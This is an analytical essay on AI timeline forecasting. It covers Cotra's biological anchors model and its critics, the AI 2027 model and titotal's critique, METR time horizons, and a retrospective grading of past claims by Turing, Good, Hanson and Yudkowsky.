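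Training is the stage at which an AI system learns, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over many examples. It takes far more computation than running the finished system. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and estimated the total for training as

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the finished system does per second. A colleague had estimated the brain's computation at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra took a middle value of 10¹⁵ and multiplied it by ten, assuming that human designs would be less efficient than the brain.

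N is the number of rounds of practice the system needs, and it grows with the system's number of parameters. Cotra used the design of existing neural networks to estimate that the system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. That makes N roughly 10¹³.

H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds the system must act before it can tell how well it did. Someone playing a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. A horizon of one second gives a total of 10²⁹ FLOP, and a horizon of one year gives about 3 × 10³⁶.

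Cotra estimated the total in three other, quite different ways. A child's brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP. The right comparison may instead be everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since they first evolved. Her last estimate treats the information in the human genome as the system's parameters. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) gives round figures for all six estimates in a long summary of her work.

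| Basis of the estimate | Training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

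A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make training affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the amount of it needed every two to three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of national output.

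A simplified version of her calculation assumes that the system needs 10³³ FLOP and that both halvings take 2.5 years. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and better algorithms make that worth 1.6 × 10²⁷. The effective computation that the largest budget can buy then grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches 10³³ FLOP in about 2040, at a cost of about $180 billion.

Cotra did this for every estimate, with a wide range of uncertainty around each, and combined the results. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced her work, she warned that many inputs were "very much in flux". She also pointed out that the model estimates when the computation will become affordable, not when the AI will arrive. She thought it would overstate the chances in the short run, because a lack of data or testing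 could still hold developers back. She thought it would understate them for dates as far off as 2075, because people would probably have found another way to build the AI by then.

Scott Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs to values he preferred, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. His changes largely cancelled each other out, so the model could still be very sensitive to each input. He made algorithms improve faster, with the computation they need halving every 1.5 years, and made computers get cheaper more slowly, with the price of computation halving every 3.5 years. Together, Cotra's two rates multiply what a dollar can achieve by 1.7 a year, and Alexander's multiply it by 1.9.

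### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky objected to the method itself, which dated AGI by comparing the computation available to computers with the brain's. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could get 20 watts of power. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he thought they used computation just as differently.

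He argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and without the other two they can't work out the date, just as nobody could date the danger in his joke about Mad Science.

Cotra had accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computation required at regular intervals. Yudkowsky tested that assumption against the past. He wrote that if it were right, researchers with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. But in 2006 nobody knew how to turn that much extra computation into better results, because nobody could train networks with many layers. New methods had made some things possible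 for the first time, which a steady fall in the computation required doesn't capture.

He was also suspicious of Cotra's median of 32 years because it roughly fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule from the 1980s that forecasters always put advanced AI thirty years away. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable inputs would produce whatever date its maker found reasonable.

Yudkowsky still thought Cotra's forecast was probably too late, though he declined to name a year himself. He argued that researchers keep learning and look for the most efficient route to a result, so by 2050 they would almost certainly have found a more efficient method than any known in 2020. In the essay, which is a dialogue, he has Open Philanthropy object that a calculation can't be both uninformative and predictably too late. He conceded that there was "some justice to that" but replied that her calculation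 gave very little information about the date, and that his own view of AI, for other reasons, implied an earlier date than hers.

He also rejected the idea that an uncertain forecaster should move towards a later date, because spreading a forecast over more years can imply more confidence that AGI won't arrive soon. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might put the median another 50,000 years ahead. That distribution is extremely wide, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years.

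Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation had commissioned the forecast, answered that Yudkowsky had misread its purpose. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* sets out his view, and his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* applies it to the dispute. In his reading, Cotra had described one very expensive way to build transformative AI. Once somebody can afford that method, somebody will probably use it or find a cheaper one, so her dates are a rough upper limit. If that is right, unforeseen methods are no objection to her model, because they can only make the date earlier.

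The limit holds only if the expensive method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He guessed that GPT, the type of language model OpenAI was building, would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4 if companies just made it bigger. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT would be a strong contender for reaching advanced AI, given enough computation and decades of further research.

Karnofsky also disputed that past forecasts fitted Platt's law closely. His own median was forty years away, and some people who had used the same report had medians of fifteen years or less. He thought better of Moravec's forecast than Yudkowsky did. Most people in 1988 thought human-level AI was nowhere near, and Karnofsky considered Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 very good by comparison. But that judgement relied on Karnofsky's own forecast of about 2060, which could also be wrong.

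Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, commented under the essay that anyone who says a method never works should name a better one. As far as he could tell, past forecasts based on biology had done relatively well compared with the alternatives. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, defended using a distribution over dates because people need one to decide, for example, whether to start graduate school or which research to take up. He thought Cotra's framework was the best way to get one. But he replaced her six estimates of the computation needed with his own distribution, and he thought algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

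Kokotajlo's defence is sound up to a point, since anyone who plans for the future acts as if some dates are more likely than others. Yudkowsky accepted this too, but he complained that writing the distribution down, with 169 pages of calculation behind it, would make people trust it more than they should.

### The input that moved the date

In February 2026 Scott Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had been roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Her forecasts were impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to spend billions of dollars on data centres for AI. AI had also improved mainly because companies used more computation, as her model assumed. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of method to overturn the calculation, but none had appeared.

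Cotra's main error was underestimating progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI measured about 200%, a threefold gain. She also left out the length of training runs, which companies kept increasing. She expected effective computation, the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of that gap. Over five years, effective computation would increase about 600-fold at the rate she expected and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

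Cotra had taken her rate of algorithmic progress mostly from a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected slower progress on a task as broad as transformative AI. But matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

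In the simplified calculation above, replacing Cotra's halving time with a threefold gain each year moves the date from 2040 to 2030. A fuller model gave a similar result. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research to Cotra's approach, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that one wrong input can ruin a forecast that is right about nearly everything else. The uncertainty around Cotra's median should have allowed for such an error, but she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified the reason two years after her report came out. The model used single values for important inputs, including the halving times, so it left out uncertainty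 about growth rates. The anonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had also warned that the model might depend on one or two inputs, and briefly mentioned algorithms.

Nobody can yet check Cotra's median against events, because 2052 is far off and people don't agree that transformative AI has arrived. Alexander instead compares it with what forecasters now expect. He is not neutral, because he helped write *AI 2027*, which forecast a much earlier date. But he can show that she got a growth rate wrong, and that her own model gives a much earlier date when the measured rate is used.

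Yudkowsky was more accurate about the direction of change than about the reasons for it. He argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because someone would invent better ones. So far the evidence favours existing methods, the route he considered less likely.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. When they published it, none of them had 2027 as their median date, but all thought it was plausible. They backed the story with a numerical model, mainly by the forecaster Eli Lifland, that estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming the company's best engineers can, but faster and more cheaply.

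The simpler version of the model uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that each AI completes with a given reliability, which is called the AI's time horizon. The model starts from the horizon of the best AI in early 2025 and assumes that a superhuman coder needs a much longer one. The number of doublings in between, and the time each takes, determine the date. The model then moves the date earlier to account for AI's help with the research, and repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to get a distribution of dates. The other version estimates when AI will master a set of research engineering tests, then adds time for everything that makes real work harder than the tests.

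titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the shape of the growth curve. A computational physicist who writes under that name, titotal had gone through the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long. Lifland had given a 45% chance to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then all the doublings there will ever be take

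D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of one working month from two very different starting points, not counting any help from AI itself.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
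|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

An AI that starts from one second takes 44 months longer than one that starts from 15 minutes if the doubling time is constant, but only 11 months longer if each doubling is faster than the last. The forecast with shrinking doublings therefore depends very little on how good AI is today, which is the one thing METR had measured. As in the model of AI research with a feedback above its threshold, the assumption about acceleration largely determines the result.

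titotal found little evidence for this curve, and showed that it didn't fit METR's record of earlier AI systems well. He also thought the published graphs gave a misleading idea of what the code did, and that the more complicated version was worse than the simple one. Lifland checked the article for mistakes before it came out and published a revised model that June. By titotal's account, it met some of his objections but not most of them.

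Lifland and his colleagues answered that the model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let other people criticise and improve it. They also argued that it was plausible in principle for each doubling to take less time than the last, because an AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one. This is a reasonable argument for the direction of the change, but it doesn't imply the 10% figure.

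*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model should fit past data, and finds titotal's critique too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of his criticism, and its author had already set the chance that each doubling takes less time than the last to about zero when trying out the code. titotal's biggest worry was that people were basing life decisions on such models, and his critics asked what people should use instead. Someone who ignores every model still has to decide whether to save for retirement, and that decision also depends on what they expect to happen.

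At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its original model had. The date moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier.

In February 2026 the group also graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*, and found that quantities such as test scores and spending had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update in July put this nearer 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. In the story, a company has superhuman coders by March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, that would slip to March 2028, and at 75% to about November 2027.

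These results deserve some caution because the forecasters graded themselves, and Kurzweil graded himself at least twice as high as anyone else did. Predictions without numbers may have scored better partly because they are easier to read generously. Most of the dramatic events in the story follow from an acceleration in 2027, which early results can hardly test, just as decades of growth couldn't test the collapse in *The Limits to Growth*.

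### How much the dates depend on the question

The AI Futures Project's members have usually put their medians within a few years of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Cotra's forecast of 2052, which Alexander considers no longer plausible, is close to that expert median.

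Different definitions explain part of this gap of nearly twenty years. The institute's panel forecast AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, which requires far more than superhuman coding. The panel's dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the median date would be later. But the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project expects AI that automates coding to gain the other abilities fairly soon afterwards. The two groups also disagree about whether progress will accelerate.

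The wording of a question can affect a forecast even more than the choice of experts. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

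An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. People may picture a robot surgeon when they read "occupation" and a quiz question when they read "task". Given this inconsistency, neither date can be a direct measure of what researchers believe. An earlier version of the survey, of 352 researchers, had the same inconsistency, and Scott Alexander mentioned it when he cited the result as support for a date around 2050.

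Forecasts from measured trends avoid this difficulty but have a similar one, because they depend on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days for AI systems released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and about 196 days for the full series since 2019. The best system in its table, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of a little over five hours. Five more doublings would bring the horizon to about a working month.

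| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Time from 5.3 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years |

The choice of period depends on why progress sped up. Around 2024, companies began training AI systems to reason at length before answering. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats this as one of only two real breaks in the trends, along with the faster growth in training runs from about 2010. The trend since 2024 is the best guide if the new methods keep giving gains at the same rate, but the longer series is better if they gave a single boost that is now running out. More time must pass before anyone can tell from the data which is true. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, close to METR's middle figure, though the institute's estimate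 is for tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time.

By then METR had estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The AI Futures Project had guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously speeding up its own development. So the most careful measurements stop well short of the range needed to test that forecast.

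### What a dated model adds

Someone who predicts only that AI will transform the economy, without saying when, can't make Cotra's mistake of assuming that algorithms grow 30% more efficient each year. But her mistake was useful because she had written down the rate, its source and how little she trusted it, so Epoch could measure the same quantity and Crox could see what difference it made. The result was a better estimate of how fast AI was improving, which is valuable even to people who don't believe in any of the anchors.

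Writing down inputs also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people with medians of 2035 and 2060 may agree about budgets and prices and differ only about how much computation is enough. If they had shared only their medians, or only the opinion that AI is coming soon, they would have had no inputs to check. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares several of Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament.

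titotal's criticism depended on the same openness. Anyone can say that progress in AI will feed on itself. Only when Lifland turned this into a rule about doublings could titotal put in a different starting point and find that the answer barely changed. The general claim may still be true, but its supporters now know that they need evidence about how quickly doublings shrink.

A model also gives critics with a directional argument a specific estimate to dispute. Yudkowsky's claim that researchers would find methods that needed less compute implied little on its own, but combined with Cotra's median, it implied that AGI would probably come before 2052. Such a claim is easier to test than one about AI in general because it specifies which estimate is supposed to be wrong and in which direction.

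Three versions of the forecast gave medians decades apart, but all made transformative AI more likely than not before 2100. The median was 2065 with Alexander's inputs in 2022, 2052 with Cotra's, and 2030 in Davidson's version with Epoch's measured rates. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky admits that the method has little history behind it, but he relies mainly on the broader conclusion that the computation will probably become affordable this century. That claim is much weaker than a median year, though stronger than a direction, and it may have been enough for a foundation deciding whether to fund AI safety at all.

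The most important input, the computation needed to train a transformative system, is still the hardest to check. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* leaves it out because the tournament had no question about it. Researchers can measure prices, budgets and algorithms every year, but they can measure this requirement directly only once somebody has built the system. Until then they can rule out low values, as they did when AI trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP turned out not to be transformative, but they can't tell how much higher the true value is.

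## Undated claims about advanced AI

People have made undated forecasts about advanced AI since the first computers, and by late 2026 enough has happened to grade some of them. A claim is right if something has happened that the people who denied it would have to accept as confirming it. It is wrong if the opposite has happened or it missed its deadline, and otherwise it is pending. The credit a forecaster deserves also depends on what could have counted against the claim and how many informed people would have disagreed with it at the time.

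### Turing and Good

In a May 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that it was "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, and warned that a machine that could think might think better than people do. In another talk, which *Mocking AI Panic* quotes, he thought it probable that once machines had started to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers." He dated this danger only by saying that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

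Most scientists would have disagreed with Turing, who thought they regarded talk of mechanical brains as a newspaper stunt. Newspaper readers would have been less surprised, because reporters in the 1940s had already warned that the computer could become "the monster in control".

Turing's claim that machines would do things that take thought in a person is right. Computers now prove theorems and write working programs, and most people who still deny that computers think no longer dispute what they can do. His claim that it would then not take long for machines to overtake people is unresolved for thinking as a whole. In chess, a program could beat ordinary club players in 1967, and it took thirty more years for one to beat the world champion. Turing never said how long he meant, so it is unclear whether thirty years counts against his claim.

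Turing was much more exact about conversation. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer with a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Ordinary personal computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program could play nearly that well. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a particular kind of person. The questioners picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. A machine did eventually play as well as Turing predicted, but it took about 75 years instead of 50 and far more than a billion bits of storage.

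*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good expected such a machine to set off an intelligence explosion, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his view wasn't unusual among AI researchers. In the same year, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

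Good's undated claim hasn't been tested, because nobody has built an AI that is clearly better than people at designing AI. If someone built one and its successors improved no faster than before, that would count against his claim. AI systems already write much of the code that companies use to build the next ones, but people direct the work, and no machine surpasses people at everything.

He also made a claim about how people would build an ultraintelligent machine, and that claim has done worse so far. He thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. Today's most capable systems came from training very large networks on human writing, and the companies that built them had no such theory. If these systems lead to an ultraintelligent machine, Good will have been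 right that people would build one and mostly wrong about how. He began the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building the machine early, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky now believes.

### The 2008 debate, eighteen years later

In 2008, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on, including two ways to build a machine intelligence. Programmers could write it by hand, using a few big insights and many small ones, or engineers could scan a human brain in detail and run a copy on a computer, which he called emulation. They disagreed modestly about which would come first. Hanson leaned towards emulation, which he thought would take two to six decades, and Yudkowsky towards hand-coding.

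In today's AI systems, engineers write the program that trains a large network, but the network acquires its abilities from data instead of having them coded by hand. This is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation than to brain emulation, since it doesn't copy anyone's brain. Emulation remains far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Hanson's six decades run until 2068, so his claim about which would come first isn't strictly wrong yet, but few people would now bet on it.

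The two men also disagreed about much else that events have since helped to settle.

| Question | Yudkowsky in the debate | Hanson in the debate | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a huge hand-written store of facts help AI? | No | Probably | No |
| Would one developer's improvements help its rivals? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Would progress depend on vast computing power? | No | Largely | Yes |
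| Would human-level AI take many decades or longer? | Nobody could know | Probably | Pending, but progress has been much faster than Hanson expected |
| Would one AI suddenly overpower everyone? | Quite possibly | Almost certainly not | It hasn't happened |

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, covers several of these questions. For each one, the reviewer asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but the sample is small and readers of the review disputed several of the verdicts.

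Yudkowsky's clearest success concerns Cyc, a project in which people enter facts about the world by hand, such as that Bob works as an engineer. Hanson admired Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as bogus. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do, and he expected Cyc to manage little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson also predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come well before AIs able to use random human writing. Language models learned from random human writing, and their makers did not need Cyc.

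Hanson's best forecast came from economics. In 2008 every AI project had its own design. Yudkowsky inferred that improvements would be hard to transfer between them, so whoever got ahead would stay ahead. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety and then converge on one design, as they had after the era of steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes. Most leading AI systems now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Commenters under the review were less convinced that AIs can pass on what they have learned. Separately trained language models can't easily merge their knowledge, and developers often train new models from scratch.

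Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and most of the famous results depended on it. Epoch AI has measured rapid improvement in algorithms too, so Yudkowsky was right that they matter but wrong that progress could do without the hardware. He has since suggested that researchers use so much computation because they aren't clever enough to manage with less. That may be true, but showing it would require building a human-level mind on an old desktop.

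Hanson did worst on how fast AI would progress. He had asked researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers. Paul Christiano revisited those answers in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, had answered 5%. At a steady rate, reaching human ability would then take 400 years from the start. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles like those from her research, and it got nine right. The puzzles cover only part of human analogical reasoning, but they were hard for computers when Mitchell worked on them.

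### The sudden jump

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely a single AI was to jump suddenly from near powerlessness to overwhelming power. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still thought it "quite unlikely" that a new design could take one team from tiny to ruling the world within weeks.

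Even learning that the jump would never happen would barely distinguish the two. A forecaster who gave it a 1% chance would score only 0.14 bits better than one who gave it 10%. If the jump happened, the 10% forecaster would score 3.3 bits better. Eighteen years without a jump is even weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky expected one only after AI became good enough to improve itself.

The kind of organisation that could make such a jump has changed more. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that leading AI projects already cost billions of dollars, and that a team of nine taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later another commenter counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence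 against his view. By late 2026 several American and Chinese companies were competing with models of broadly similar ability.

This favours Hanson's picture of many competitors, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump by one of them. The original claim was about an AI that starts out nearly powerless. A leading company's AI now starts with vast computing power and millions of users, so it would need to gain less power.

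Hanson's forecast that the economy would enter a much faster growth mode hasn't been tested either. World output is still growing at its usual rate, but this would be true now whether or not such a change was coming.

### Why nobody has tested the faster engineers

AI progress sped up after 2024 on both Epoch AI's index of AI tests and METR's time horizons. Someone might count this as a success for Yudkowsky's forecast that progress would speed up once much faster minds replaced human engineers.

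People were still doing the engineering, including the work on training models to reason at length that probably caused the speed-up, so it isn't an example of AI accelerating its own development. In a September 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the feedback supports the same conclusion.

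AI writes code far faster than a person can, but this is a weak test of the claim while people do the rest of the work. Suppose writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the project takes 77.5% as long as before. If AI makes it a million times as fast, the project still takes about 75% as long, because people have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

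Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require AI that does all the research, thinks much faster than people and has the chips and budget that they would have had. If it made slower progress than human engineers would have, the claim would be wrong. A slowdown alone wouldn't refute it, because good ideas might be running out and people might have slowed down even more. Almost everyone expects the claim to hold, so only a failure would be very informative.

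### The order of automation

For decades most people who wrote about automation expected machines to take over routine and manual work well before writing, drawing and programming. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne quantified this expectation. With the help of machine learning experts, they judged whether computers could do the work of each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps over a decade or two.

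| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
| Roofers | 90% |
| Dishwashers | 77% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Developers of software applications | 4% |
| Painters, sculptors and illustrators | 4% |
| Writers and authors | 4% |

AI researchers expected something similar. In the 2016 survey of 352 of them, whose forecasts for tasks and occupations were inconsistent, they typically predicted that machines would fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022 and write a good school essay by about 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022. Several companies have since shown robots folding laundry slowly, but people still do the job in most shops.

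Computers learned to write usable paragraphs before robots became common in kitchens or on roofs, which is nearly the reverse of the predicted order. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated which tasks language models could help people do in half the time. Occupations that involve a lot of writing or programming were among the most exposed. Dishwashers, short-order cooks and roofers' helpers had no exposed tasks. The study covered only language models and software built on them, so it would have missed any progress in robotics, but robotics has progressed much less.

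The evidence from employment is weaker. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to follow workers in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had mostly kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the fall, though Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to control for shocks that hit whole firms. Companies still employ large numbers of writers and programmers. The forecast was wrong about which work machines would learn to do first, but it is too early to say whether it was also wrong about which jobs would disappear first.

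Part of the forecast was right. Computers took over a great deal of routine office work, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Frey and Osborne also knew that robots were clumsy, and listed handling objects in cramped or irregular places as one of the main obstacles to automation.

They misjudged writing and drawing because they thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was that people couldn't state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. That was a sensible view if someone had to state them, but a network can learn what good prose looks like from billions of pages without anyone defining it. The internet happened to hold enormous quantities of text, pictures and code, but no comparable record of how hard a cook grips an egg. A bad paragraph also does almost no harm, and the program can try again, whereas a robot that drops plates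 breaks them. The amount of digital data and the harm done by failed attempts turned out to matter more than how difficult people find the work.

Hans Moravec had given reasons in 1988 to expect a different order. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He thought seeing and moving only feel easy to us because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Many AI researchers knew his argument, but few concluded from it that computers would threaten novelists' work more than roofers'. The usual forecast seemed so obvious that the people who made it would have earned little credit if it had come true.

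### May Yudkowsky claim foresight?

Yudkowsky has said that later events fit his side of the debate with Hanson better than Hanson's. In April and May 2022, he mocked the forecasters on Metaculus, who had twice brought forward their predicted date for a weak form of general AI by several years. The second change followed the release of Gato, a DeepMind network that could play video games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't changed his mind at all, and that others were updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had anticipated years before.

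His criticism rests on the sound principle that if people can predict which way a forecast will move, it leaves out something they know. A forecaster who says 2042 today but expects to say 2035 next year, for example, already has a reason to name an earlier date.

Jotto999, a pseudonymous forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky hadn't earned the right to boast. In this view, a forecasting record consists of predictions registered in advance, stated with probabilities, and worded clearly enough that people agree on whether they came true. The record also needs enough predictions to rule out luck and selective memory. Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps saying a recession is coming, adds that nobody can predict when, and takes credit every time the market falls.

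Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. After the first move he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would move again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre replied that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, added that the date moved so much that it was likely to drop by five years at some point in three years anyway. The forecast soon moved in the other direction, from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September.

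Yudkowsky's defenders argued partly that he had claimed less than his critics thought. Daniel Kokotajlo said he would have scoffed if Yudkowsky had boasted of a great forecasting record, but that the quotations didn't show him doing so, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that someone can reasonably think Metaculus is wrong about one very hard question without claiming to beat it on others. Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky's general position had held up well. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had said that AGI was important and coming sooner than people thought, when many others expected it in 50 to 100 years or never.

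That is some evidence of foresight, but less than it seems. When opinions on a question range from "soon" to "never", some people will hold each extreme view. If events then move towards one extreme, the people who held that view look prescient whether or not they reasoned well.

It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky should have given dates at all. He had written that naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions. Another commenter, adamShimi, supported him, comparing a precise forecast from too little information to picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it *the* solution. Jotto999 replied that a very uncertain forecaster can give a very wide range, and that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. Yudkowsky could also have shown his calibration on questions about the next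 three years, even if this would have shown little about his accuracy over the next thirty.

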